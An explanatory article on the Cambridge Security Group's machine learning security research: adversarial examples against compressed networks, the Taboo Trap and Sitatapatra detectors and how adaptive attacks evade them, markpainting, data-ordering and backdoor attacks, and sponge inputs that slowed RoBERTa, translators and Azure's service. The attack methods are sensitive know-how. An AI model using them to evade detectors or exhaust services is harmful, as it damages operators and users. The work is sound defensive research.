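# Machine learning security research in Cambridge's Computer Laboratory security group

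## What are the Cambridge security group and machine learning security?

The Security Group is part of the University of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, long known as the Computer Laboratory. Its members study how computer systems fail, especially when someone is trying to make them fail. From about 2018, Ross Anderson, a professor in the group, and several of his students and colleagues turned to machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning security is the study of attacks on such programs and defences against them.

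### The group and its outlook

The Cambridge security group took up machine learning late and had many other interests. The University of Cambridge's *Security Group* page mentions cryptology, formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design behaves as intended), hardware design, biometrics and the robustness of distributed systems. A University of Cambridge (2013) poster gave the group's size as five full-time faculty members and eleven full-time postdoctoral researchers, with subjects ranging from passwords and malware to medical records, industrial control systems and the psychology of deception.

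According to a case study for the REF, the national assessment of research at British universities, payment-security research under Anderson led companies to redesign the programming interfaces of hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks keep cryptographic keys. In the group's hardware laboratory, Sergei Skorobogatov developed ways to attack microchips with lasers. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which opened in 2015, collects data on spam, fraud and underground forums and shares it with researchers elsewhere. Another team works on CHERI, a set of processor mechanisms that limit the harm from software flaws. According to the University of Cambridge, these mechanisms have begun to appear in commercial chip designs.

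In his *Curriculum Vitae* of September 2023, Anderson gives the laboratory's maxim as "good research comes from real problems". He wrote that engineers learn more from one bridge that falls down than from a hundred that stay up, and he spent much of his career studying real failures in cash machines, electricity meters and medical databases.

He read mathematics at Cambridge, then worked on cash machine security for Barclays and helped design prepayment electricity meters in South Africa. In his mid-thirties he returned to Cambridge for a doctorate under Roger Needham, then head of the Computer Laboratory and co-inventor of a well-known authentication protocol. He became a lecturer in 1995 and Professor of Security Engineering in 2003, and from 2021 he also held a part-time chair at Edinburgh. He died in March 2024 (Beresford, 2024).

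Frank Stajano was one of Anderson's first doctoral students and later became a professor in the same group. In *Ross John Anderson*, a memoir for the Royal Society, Stajano (2025) recalls that Anderson liked to repeat Needham's recipe for a research group, which was to recruit the best people and let them work on what excites them. Anderson's students each had a separate interest rather than working as a team on one large project. He offered opportunities and left it to the students to take them up.

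Security engineering connected these interests. Anderson defined it as "building systems to remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance". This definition covers burglary, clerical errors and power cuts alike, and it applies to the complete system. Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, with editions in 2001, 2008 and 2020, applies the idea to fields ranging from banking to nuclear command. In Stajano's summary, no single technology such as encryption makes a system secure, and an engineer who neglects operations, insiders, users or incentives will fail.

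A court case from Anderson's student days shows what he had in mind. Customers of British banks complained of cash withdrawals they had not made. The banks replied that their systems were secure and hinted that the customers were the fraudsters. Two thousand customers sued thirteen banks, with Anderson as their expert witness, and a judge split the case into small individual claims. The following year the police caught a man who had been making such withdrawals, and he went to jail. The banks had a reason to deny that fraud was possible, because admitting it would have lost them money and damaged their reputations.

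### How a neural network learns and runs

Almost all the machine learning systems in the group's papers are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, then outputs other numbers, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters. They start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

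Training is the work of adjusting the parameters until the answers become good. The developer chooses a loss function, which measures how far an output lies from the correct one. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly, and the full set of these rates is the gradient. The gradient points towards higher loss, so each adjustment moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. To compute the gradient over a whole dataset before every adjustment would take far too long. Developers therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD): training by many small corrections, each computed from a randomly drawn batch of data. One correction looks like this:

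θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the parameters before step k, Lₖ for the average loss on the k-th batch, ∇Lₖ for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With 50,000 photographs in batches of 100, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 500 steps. Training usually runs for many epochs.

A batch of 100 photographs gives only a rough estimate of the gradient over all 50,000. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is normally harmless. If every batch is equally likely to be chosen, the batch gradients average out to the true gradient, although any one of them may be far from it. The method therefore depends on random sampling, but the paper observes that developers rarely test or enforce this.

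Once training ends, the developer normally freezes the model's parameters and puts it to use, a stage called inference. The distinction between training and inference matters for security because an attacker may have access to the data during training, but at inference is usually just another user sending requests.

A network computes only with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A dictionary with an entry for every word would be enormous and would still lack unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore compile a dictionary of common words and fragments of words, called tokens, and software splits each text into these before the network processes it. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the word "Athazagoraphobia", whose sixteen letters make four tokens: "ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia". With one typing error, the word still has sixteen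 letters but makes seven tokens. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, called its embedding. A common type of translation model produces its output one token at a time, and computes each new token from all the input tokens and all the output so far. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of tokens, which can differ between texts with the same number of letters.

### Security goals and threat models

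Security engineers classify the harm an attacker can do by which of three classic goals it violates: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. An attacker violates it by, for example, working out from a medical model's answers that a certain patient's record was in the training data. Integrity means that data and results remain correct. It fails when a doctored image of a cheque leads a bank's software to read the wrong amount. Availability means that a system responds in time. A driverless car whose vision software recognises a pedestrian two seconds late has an availability problem, even if the recognition is accurate.

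Researchers had not given confidentiality, integrity and availability equal attention. Shumailov and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the established attacks on machine learning targeted confidentiality or integrity. According to Stajano, Anderson had long taught his undergraduates that availability and integrity matter more in practice than confidentiality.

The goals overlap. If someone tampers with training data so that a model never becomes accurate, the result could count as a loss of integrity or of availability. Shumailov and colleagues counted lower accuracy as an integrity failure and used "availability" only for the time and effort that training takes, though they acknowledged that other definitions exist.

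No claim that a system is secure, or broken, means much without a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The one in *Sponge Examples* is a typical specimen. The attacker wants to waste the target's time or energy and can submit inputs without any limit on their rate, but has no physical access to the machine and cannot reconfigure it. The paper then distinguishes attackers by their knowledge:

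- In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, meaning its design and its parameters. Somebody who downloads an openly published model is in this position.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the response, like a customer of an online translation service.
- A "blind" attacker cannot even measure the response, and has to prepare inputs on some other model and hope that they work on the target.

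White-box attackers have the easier task because they can compute gradients as a developer does, but with respect to the input, and so find the change to a picture or a sentence that does the most damage. Black-box attackers can't compute the gradient directly. They may build an attack on their own model and transfer it to the target, since different models often share weaknesses. They may estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and observing how the output changes. Or they may use a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate inputs, keeps the most harmful and recombines them over many rounds. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of attacks that waste time or energy, still divides attacks on finished models into white-box and black-box.

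"Black-box" describes what attackers can know about a model, but they may still control other parts of the system. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, the black-box attacker has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data, but controls part of the system that delivers the data during training, such as a disk, a file system or a sampling routine. Few customers of an online service could gain that control. When two papers report success in a "black-box setting", the reader has to check what each attacker controls.

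### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat as a dog after its pixel values are shifted by amounts too small to notice. Researchers found such inputs first for images and later for text. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is because a letter, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount, and people notice misspellings and odd synonyms.

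Data poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with the data it learns from. For example, a spammer could poison a mail filter by getting a few thousand advertisements labelled "legitimate" into its training set.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input switches on. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of an adversary who adds a red pixel above every tank in a set of training images. The model learns to associate the pixel with the label and then classifies other objects under a red pixel as tanks. It can still perform normally on images without the pixel, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. Classic poisoning and backdoor attacks both require the attacker to add or alter training data, and a defender can look for those changes.

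### The authors and their papers

Researchers from different groups and, increasingly, different universities collaborated on the work. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote most of the papers, did his doctorate with Anderson. Nicholas Boucher and David Khachaturov were also Anderson's research students. Yiren Zhao and Robert Mullins worked at Cambridge too, but Mullins's field was computer architecture, the design of processors, and he was not in the Security Group. Nicolas Papernot, a specialist in machine learning security, was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Bosch, the German engineering company, funded much of the machine learning research.

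The collaboration spread beyond Cambridge as its members moved. Shumailov became a postdoctoral fellow in Papernot's laboratory, according to his page there, *Ilia Shumailov*. By 2023 he was a Junior Research Fellow at Christ Church, Oxford, where the machine learning researcher Yarin Gal also worked. Zhao went to Imperial College London. *Sponge Examples* (2020) has six authors, five of whom gave Cambridge as their only affiliation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) also has six, but only two gave a Cambridge address: Anderson, who also gave Edinburgh, and the mathematician Zakhar Shumaylov, whose surname differs from Ilia Shumailov's by one letter. It is therefore fair to call the earlier papers "Cambridge work", but the term fits the 2024 paper only loosely.

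Anderson is a co-author of all the main papers. By the date on which each first became public, they are:

- September 2018: *To Compress or Not to Compress*, on adversarial examples and networks that developers have shrunk to save computation
- November 2018: *The Taboo Trap*, on the detection of adversarial examples
- June 2020: *Sponge Examples*, on inputs that cost a model time and energy
- April 2021: *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, on the order of training data
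- June 2021: *Markpainting*, on protecting images from automated editing
- June 2021: *Bad Characters*, on hidden changes to the encoding of text
- November 2021: *Trojan Source*, on similar changes in the source code of programs
- September 2022: *Talking Trojan*, on how suppliers handled the reports of these flaws
- Autumn 2022: *ImpNet*, on backdoors in compiled neural networks
- April 2023: *Boosting Big Brother*, on text encodings and search engines
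- May 2023: *The Curse of Recursion*, on models that learn from the output of other models
- June 2023: *When Vision Fails*, on a proposed defence against encoding attacks
- June 2023: *Machine Learning Needs Its Own Randomness Standard*, on random number generators
- July 2024: *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the version of *The Curse of Recursion* in the journal *Nature*

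## How did the group come to study attacks on machine learning?

The group came to machine learning through signal processing, the analysis of sounds, images and radio waves. In the 1990s Hollywood hoped that copyright marks, signals that owners hide in pictures or recordings, would help it control the copying of films, music and computer games. A mark is useful only if it survives whatever a copier does to the file. Anderson recalls on his home page that he and his colleagues broke several marking schemes in 1997, including one called echo hiding. Other researchers broke a later industry scheme that used echo hiding, but withdrew their paper from a 2001 workshop after legal threats from Hollywood.

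Anderson's team also wrote Stirmark, a program that distorts a marked file to test whether the mark survives. According to Anderson's CV, it became the industry's standard test. A distortion that people hardly notice can stop software from finding a mark. Adversarial examples exploit the same difference between what people perceive and what software measures.

### Machine learning as an attacker's tool

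The group first used machine learning to improve attacks on other things, mainly phones. These attacks used side channels, which are physical by-products of computing, such as sound, movement or timing, that can reveal secrets. In 2013 members of the group showed that a hostile app could recover a PIN using the phone's camera and microphone. The camera's picture of the user's face shifts as each tap moves the phone, and the microphone picks up the clicks. In 2016 they recovered text that people had entered by sliding a finger across the keyboard, using only the timing of interrupts, which are signals that hardware sends to the processor when it needs a response.

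In 2019 they showed that an app listening through a phone's microphones could recover PINs and short words from sound alone. A screen sounds slightly different depending on where a finger taps it, and two microphones are enough to locate the tap. The following year Almos Zarandy, Shumailov and Anderson showed that a smart speaker up to half a metre away could also pick up the taps, even with some noise in the room. According to the *Security engineering* page of the group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, everyone had assumed that on-screen keyboards were too quiet for this kind of attack.

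By then Shumailov had been publishing attacks on the models themselves for two years, so the two lines of work overlapped.

### Bosch's interest in machine vision

Bosch, which makes car parts including vision systems, funded the work on models because it was interested in robust machine vision, according to Anderson's CV. In his 2021 lecture slides, *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, Anderson notes that Bosch funded his student Shumailov. He explains that neural networks had recognised images far better than any other method since 2012, but that adversarial examples could fool them, and that training them to resist such examples made them worse at their ordinary task.

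According to Light Blue Touchpaper, carmakers were detuning their vision systems for fear of deceptive attacks. Anderson thought this fear was overdone, because someone could cause a crash by projecting a misleading image onto a motorway bridge, but could do so just as easily by stealing traffic cones from road works. He was more concerned about attacks that scale, where a criminal finds an image that fools one car and then uses it against every car with the same software. The group's first papers therefore dealt mostly with defence, particularly how to stop an attack on one network from working on others.

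### Does shrinking a network protect it?

Cameras, phones and cars have limited computing power, so manufacturers often compress a neural network before installing it. Pruning sets the least important parameters to zero. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) asked whether adversarial examples still work after compression. If they do, an intelligence agency could buy a cheap security camera, learn to fool it, and then fool a government product that the same firm had derived from the same full network.

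The paper considers three situations. In the first, the attacker has the compressed network and attacks it. In the second, the attacker has only the full network, perhaps because the firm started from a published one, and uses it to attack compressed versions. In the third, the attacker has a compressed network bought in a shop and uses it to attack the full one, which the firm keeps to itself.

All the attacks in the experiments use gradients with respect to the image, though not always the gradient of the loss. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does use the loss. It changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

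η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and η the change to the image. The size of the change is ε, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Zhao and colleagues used two iterative versions, which take many small steps instead of one, and a third attack, DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and moves the image towards it, so it usually needs smaller changes. The networks were LeNet5, which reads handwritten digits, and CifarNet, which sorts small photographs into ten classes.

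Compression gave little protection. Attacks carried over between full and pruned networks in both directions unless the pruning was extreme, and extreme pruning made a network too inaccurate to sell. Quantisation made almost no difference above 8 bits, but at 4 bits the attacks became somewhat less effective. The paper's explanation is that, with so few bits, large values are all capped at the same maximum, which makes it harder for an attacker to push one activation (the number a unit in the network outputs for a given input) above the others. The DeepFool attack was weakened most because its adjustments were often too small to move a value to the next permitted level.

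Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose attacks that transfer badly. When they trained two networks of the same design from different random starts, only 7% of the DeepFool images made for one LeNet5 fooled the other. For CifarNet, the figure was 60%. This makes the transfer between compressed and full versions more notable. However, they tested only two small networks and did not try the full range of settings for each attack. They compared the risk with Heartbleed, a software flaw that forced the owners of many unrelated systems to install patches.

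Later researchers have not settled the related question of whether compressing a network makes it easier or harder to fool directly. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, found that some experiments gave contradictory results, and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined the subject again.

### The Taboo Trap

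Since compression would not stop an attack from spreading, the Cambridge team looked for a defence that would, and that could run on a cheap device. Light Blue Touchpaper explains their idea with a comparison to children. Parents teach a child not to swear, but within days of starting school the child is swearing, and the broken taboo shows that it has met bad influences. A developer can likewise train a network never to produce certain outputs or activations, and treat their appearance as a sign of attack. According to Anderson's slides, the team began with forbidden outputs and moved on to activations.

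Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *The Taboo Trap*, describe the procedure for one simple kind of taboo, an upper limit on activations:

1. The developer runs the training images through an ordinary trained network and records the highest activation in each layer for each image.
2. For each layer, the developer picks a threshold from these maxima, such as a chosen percentile.
3. The developer trains the network further with an extra term in the loss: total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty. The penalty grows with the number of activations above their thresholds, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The network learns to classify normal images while keeping its activations low.
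4. In use, the device compares activations with the thresholds. If any is too high, it raises the alarm.

The alarm works to the extent that adversarial examples fool a network by driving some activations unusually high. Shumailov and colleagues tested it on LeNet5 and on two networks for small photographs, M-CifarNet and the larger ResNet18. They added projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative version of FGSM, to the attacks. The table gives the share of successful attacks that set off the alarm.

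| Attack | LeNet5 | M-CifarNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 64% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

False alarms stayed below 1% of clean images in every case. That is low for a laboratory test, but at a rate of 1%, a camera that takes thirty pictures a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

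The Taboo Trap's great advantage was how little computation it needed. In a comparison on LeNet5, it added no multiplications or parameters, while MagNet, a detector with a separate network, increased computation by 20%, and SafetyNet, another detector, multiplied it by more than 20. All three detected over 90% of FGSM attacks, but with ε at 0.8, a change large enough to be obvious in a picture. Against DeepFool, MagNet detected every attack and SafetyNet at least 82%, while the Taboo Trap detected 14%.

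Shumailov and colleagues replied that the trap was meant to stop attacks that need little computation and are used at scale. A criminal who wants one image to fool many different networks tends to use a large ε, because large changes transfer better, and the trap detects large changes. The argument is reasonable, but one attack that needs little computation still got through. FGSM with ε at 0.02 takes a single step and barely alters the picture. It cut M-CifarNet's accuracy from 89% to 4%, and the trap missed 96% of the images that fooled the network.

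### A key for each product

The taboo can also differ from one device to the next. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it and learns everything about it except a key, which the owner can change. In the Taboo Trap, the key is the choice of layers and forbidden ranges. A manufacturer could sell one version to the public and another to industry, and retrain the network with a new taboo after an attack. The team tried three taboos on LeNet5. The taboos caught between 94% and 98% of strong FGSM attacks, but their detection of PGD ranged from 61% to 94%, so the choice of key affects how well the trap works.

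*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) developed the key into a system for blocking the transfer of attacks between networks. Each key includes a formula, such as 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, and training penalises any activation x that breaks it. A second component, the guard, scales parts of each layer by random constants derived from the key, so networks with different keys develop different gradients. An image tuned to one network's gradients should then fail on another. If it still succeeds, the alarm may detect it.

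Sitatapatra's alarm did more than its guard on ResNet18 against one of the strongest attacks, devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Images that fooled one network cut a second network's accuracy to 15% without Sitatapatra and to only 21% with it, but the alarm went off for more than 95% of the images. Images made with PGD, an attack that makes finer changes, lowered the second network's accuracy from 94% to 61% and almost never triggered the alarm. The paper states that the system detects above 95% of all adversarial samples on ResNet18, but its figures support this only for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

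The extra computation ranged from 0.6% to 7.5%. Similar keys gave weaker protection because images made to attack one sometimes worked against the other.

Different keys may also help identify where an attack came from. The team made adversarial images on networks with four keys and trained a simple classifier to tell which network each image came from. The classifier was right about 90% of the time for FGSM images from the networks with the two most distinctive keys. When the team mixed in the other attacks, the classifier correctly identified fewer than a third of the images from those two networks.

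Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a security camera. A burglar can't experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but can buy a home camera from the same maker and practise on that. The maker could give each bank its own key. A separate key for every cheap home camera would be impractical, so the maker could divide those into a few dozen families that each share a key, as some makers of pay-television cards had done.

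### Attackers who know about the defence

None of this stops an attacker who has the network he wants to fool. He can compute its activations and search for an image that changes the classification while keeping every activation within bounds. *The Taboo Trap* admits that DeepFool and a more careful version of PGD can break the defence. It proposes changing the key, but this helps only until the attacker gets hold of a device with the new one. Anderson also pointed out in his slides that an alarm that developers build in during training is no help if the adversary can tamper with the training.

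*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), by other researchers, reverses the Taboo Trap's approach. The defender plants weak spots, called trapdoors, in the network during training. An attacker who follows the gradient towards a wrong answer tends to end up at a trapdoor, and the defender recognises the resulting pattern of activations. The defender must still choose how closely a pattern has to match, because a looser match catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

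A common problem with detectors is that researchers test them against existing attacks, and then somebody creates an adaptive attack, which is designed to evade the detector. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (2021) reports that adaptive attacks had broken most detection methods and concludes that detectors need mathematically verifiable performance.

In *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues presented the Certifiable Taboo Trap. If an assumption about the data holds, it is guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs of certain sizes, where size means the largest change to any one pixel. The detection rates from 2018, by contrast, describe only the attacks that the team tried. An attacker who alters the picture in a way that the guarantee doesn't cover may still avoid detection.

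The wider problem was still open in 2025, when Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of work had brought slow progress even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that lax testing had often held it back. They judged the situation worse for large language models. A detector like the Taboo Trap is therefore best regarded as a low-overhead filter that can catch crude attacks copied from another device. A manufacturer shouldn't rely on it against an opponent who has time to study the device.

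The team also attacked other kinds of models. Anderson's home page describes delayed-action attacks, some of which could serve as time bombs, on agents that learn to play games. It also describes "nudge" attacks, which move a few points in a three-dimensional scan so that a robot or driverless car mistakes one object for another.

### Markpainting

In 2021 the group returned to copyright marks, this time to protect them. Image editors had begun to offer inpainting, in which a neural network fills an erased part of a picture with plausible content. Anyone could now remove a watermark from a stock photograph or a person from a crowd. In *Markpainting*, Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) removed a participant from a photograph of the 6 January 2021 attack on the United States Capitol, and the change was hard to spot without close inspection.

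Their remedy is an adversarial example that benefits the picture's owner. The owner chooses a target for the inpainter to paint in the gap. A program measures how far the inpainter's result is from the target, both pixel by pixel and in general appearance, then adjusts the pixels outside the gap to reduce the difference. It repeats this a hundred times or more. If the target is the original picture with its watermark, the inpainter paints the watermark back in when someone tries to remove it.

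The method works because a good inpainter uses the whole picture to fill a gap. If the gap is in a squirrel's face, the inpainter has to recognise the squirrel and work out that an eye belongs there, rather than just continue the surrounding fur. The owner can therefore scatter small changes all over the picture. One altered picture can also target several inpainters at once. In a demonstration with six, a recognisable *Mona Lisa* appeared in the gap each time.

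The owner of a news photograph doesn't know which part a forger will erase, so the program trains on many random gaps. The aim is to make the inpainter fill them with a plain colour such as red, so that a removed person leaves a red patch. How well this worked depended heavily on the inpainter and the picture.

Khachaturov and colleagues took their main measurements on sixteen photographs, with gaps of three sizes and plain red, green and blue targets. They report that when the program could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the scale from black to white, markpainting cut the difference between result and target by 38% for a weak inpainter called Generative and by 78% for the more advanced EdgeConnect. At 0.05, which the paper describes as usually invisible, the reductions were about 17% and 49%. The watermark demonstration also used 0.3, so an owner who wants a strong effect has to accept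 visible changes to the picture.

The protection is also unreliable if the forger uses an inpainter the owner didn't plan for. Markpainting sometimes transferred between inpainters that shared a design or training data, but the paper says it usually doesn't. The six inpainters date from 2018 to 2020, so these results offer little assurance about newer editing software.

A forger can also counter markpainting with ordinary image processing. JPEG compression, blurring, filtering and changes of brightness or contrast each made it much less effective, much as Stirmark's distortions had once defeated copyright marks, but some of them also damaged the picture or the repair. Khachaturov and colleagues concluded that a forger would probably have to check and retouch each picture by hand, which would make bulk forgery harder.

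## How can an input make a model waste time and energy?

The Taboo Trap and markpainting both concern what a network outputs. In 2020 the group turned to how much time and energy a network uses to produce its output. A translation program can take much longer on one text than on another with the same number of letters, and an attacker who understands why can send slow texts on purpose. A sponge example is an input made to maximise the time or energy a model uses to process it. An attacker could use sponge examples to drain a phone's battery, tie up a data centre or delay a decision in a driverless car. These are attacks on availability, since the answer may still be good when it arrives.

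### Why inputs of equal size differ in cost

Chip designers and programmers usually optimise for the average case, using shortcuts that work for most inputs. Inputs for which the shortcuts fail take more time and energy to process. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov and colleagues called the difference between average and worst-case use of time and energy the energy gap. Longer texts and larger pictures take longer to process anyway, so they looked for differences among inputs with the same number of characters or pixels.

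They started from the physics. The energy of one run is

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t, with P_dynamic = α C V² f

Here t is the running time, P_static the power the chip draws when idle and P_dynamic the power it draws for computing. C is the capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuits that are active. Someone who only sends inputs can't set the voltage, but can raise α and t by making the model do more arithmetic and fetch more numbers from memory. Fetching uses far more energy than arithmetic. In the team's chip simulator, one access to main memory took 1,950 picojoules, while one multiplication took 3.7.

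The number of tokens is one cause of the gap. As described above, the tokenizer splits "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens and its misspelling into seven. An attacker can raise the count further with a string such as "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/". It has sixteen characters, the same as the correctly spelled word, but it makes sixteen tokens because no two of its characters form a familiar fragment.

In translation these extra tokens multiply. The model uses all the input tokens again for each output token, so for a given model the work grows roughly as

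cost ∝ input tokens × output tokens

If every translation had as many tokens as its source, the correct word would require 4 × 4 = 16 units, the misspelling 49 and the string with slashes 256, sixteen times as much as the correct word for the same number of characters. Real translations can be longer than their sources, because the model stops only when it produces an end-of-sentence token, and a confusing input can delay that for a long time.

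The other cause is how some specialised chips handle zeros. Many networks pass their activations through ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so these chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros in memory. If an input produces fewer zeros, the chip can skip fewer multiplications. This is the main way a picture can waste time and energy, because most vision systems first scale or crop every picture to a standard size, so the amount of computation otherwise hardly varies.

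### How the team found sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to create text inputs. It starts with a pool of random strings, runs each through the model and scores it by how much time or energy the model uses. It keeps the highest-scoring tenth, joins the left half of one string to the right half of another, sometimes swaps the halves, and changes a few words at random. It then repeats the process with the new pool. The algorithm had no information about tokens, but it soon began to put backslashes into its strings. In most cases the scores stopped rising much after about 100 rounds.

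The method works under different threat models because only the score has to change. A white-box attacker can score inputs by estimating the number of operations from the model's internals, while a black-box attacker measures the response time or, if possible, the energy used. Both kinds of black-box attack worked in tests on an English-to-French translator, though time was noisier than energy because it depended on what else the hardware was doing.

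For pictures, a white-box attacker can also use gradients. The team used a standard optimisation method, L-BFGS, to minimise

−Σₗ ‖aₗ‖₂

where aₗ is the list of activations in layer l and ‖aₗ‖₂ its overall size. Minimising the negative sum makes the activations larger in all layers at once, which tends to leave fewer zeros. Text doesn't allow such gradual changes.

A blind attacker, who can't time the target's responses, has to reuse sponge examples made for another model. Strings that the team made for one English-to-German translator increased the time and energy it used by 26 to 43 times, depending on the hardware. The same approach increased them by only 1.6 to 3.3 times on three other translators. An attacker who can time the target's responses therefore has a large advantage.

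### Results on language tasks

The table gives the white-box results on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. Each number is a multiple of the time or energy used for ordinary text of the same size. The first three rows are language-understanding tests with the RoBERTa model, and the others are translation.

| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
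|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 50 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German, 2016 model | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× | 24.2× |
| English to German, 2018 model | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
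| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The effect depended heavily on the task. For the shortest inputs in the first two tests, sponge examples used only about 1.1 times the energy of ordinary text and took no longer to process. The effect was largest for the translation models because their output could grow with their input.

Random text used nearly as many resources as a sponge example in the first two tests and half as many in the third. Shumailov and colleagues compared it to barrage jamming, in which a transmitter drowns a radar in noise without knowing anything about the radar. For translation, however, searching for sponge examples made a great difference, because random strings rarely led to very long outputs.

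Absolute time and energy figures are hard to reproduce. They sometimes differed by a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. Heat also complicates the measurements. Some sponge examples heated the GPU until it slowed down, which increased the total energy because the job took longer, and a few runs crashed the GPU's driver software.

The claims also changed between versions. In the June 2020 abstract, Shumailov and colleagues said energy use increased by a factor of 10 to 200, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to jam neural networks* reported slowdowns of over 100 times for language systems. The final version's 2021 abstract gives a factor of about 30. The measurements above support the later figure.

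### The test on Microsoft's translator

The team also attacked Microsoft Azure's commercial translation service without knowing anything about the model behind it. They fixed the input at 50 characters, kept a pool of 500 strings and ran the genetic algorithm for 50 rounds with response time as the score. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the worst strings took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some translations ran to thousands of characters. Azure's confidence scores for the translations were above 0.9, so a check for low confidence would not have caught them.

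Four consecutive runs found such strings, so an accidental slowdown of the service is unlikely to explain the results. In each run, response times rose and fell in a way that the team had not seen on their own machines. They suspected that Azure was storing recent translations, so that a successful string was quick to process the second time and the search had to find new ones.

The factor of 6,000 compares the slowest response with a very short average, and the team measured delay, not energy. They inferred that energy use had also risen by a factor of thousands, but only Microsoft could have checked. A customer would notice a six-second delay, and a service that sets aside capacity for millisecond jobs could run short if many of these strings arrived together.

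Shumailov and colleagues explain how they limited the harm from experimenting on somebody else's machines. They paid for the service and sent about 200,000 valid requests, one at a time. They used only 50 characters per request, although Azure accepted up to 10,000. They ran the tests at night in the data centre's time zone, when cooling was easier and energy cheaper. They told Microsoft about the problem and shared a draft of the paper. They stressed that they had picked Azure because they knew the platform, and that other providers would have the same weakness.

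The string with slashes looks odd to any human reader. The group's next attacks on language models exploited text encoding in ways a reader can't see.

### Why pictures make poor sponges

On seven image-recognition networks, the best sponge examples raised energy use by only 1–3% over ordinary photographs. That increase came from the simulator, which modelled a chip that skips zeros. On real GPUs, the difference was too small to observe reliably.

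The simulator's figures also show that a better search could not have raised energy use much further. With ordinary photographs, a chip that skipped zeros used 87% as much energy on the network ResNet-18 as a chip without the shortcut. With sponge examples it used 90%. An image that left no zeros could therefore have raised energy use by only about 15% over an ordinary photograph. The shortcut still saved at least 10% of the energy on every network listed in the paper, so the figures do not support the statement in Shumailov and colleagues' conference slides that for some vision tasks they had "fully negated benefits from acceleration".

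Random noise took less energy to process than ordinary photographs, the reverse of what happened with text. Müller and Quiring worked out why in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024). They noticed that both the sponge images and the most energy-intensive natural photographs consisted mostly of areas of a single colour.

A vision network first detects small patterns such as edges. A flat area contains none, so its outputs all lie close to zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales the outputs and shifts them up or down by amounts fixed in training. In the networks that Müller and Quiring examined, the shift was more often upwards. A small upward shift makes all the outputs from a flat area positive, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then leaves them unchanged. Busy pictures, of which random noise is the busiest, produce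 widely spread outputs, many of which stay negative after the same shift and become zeros.

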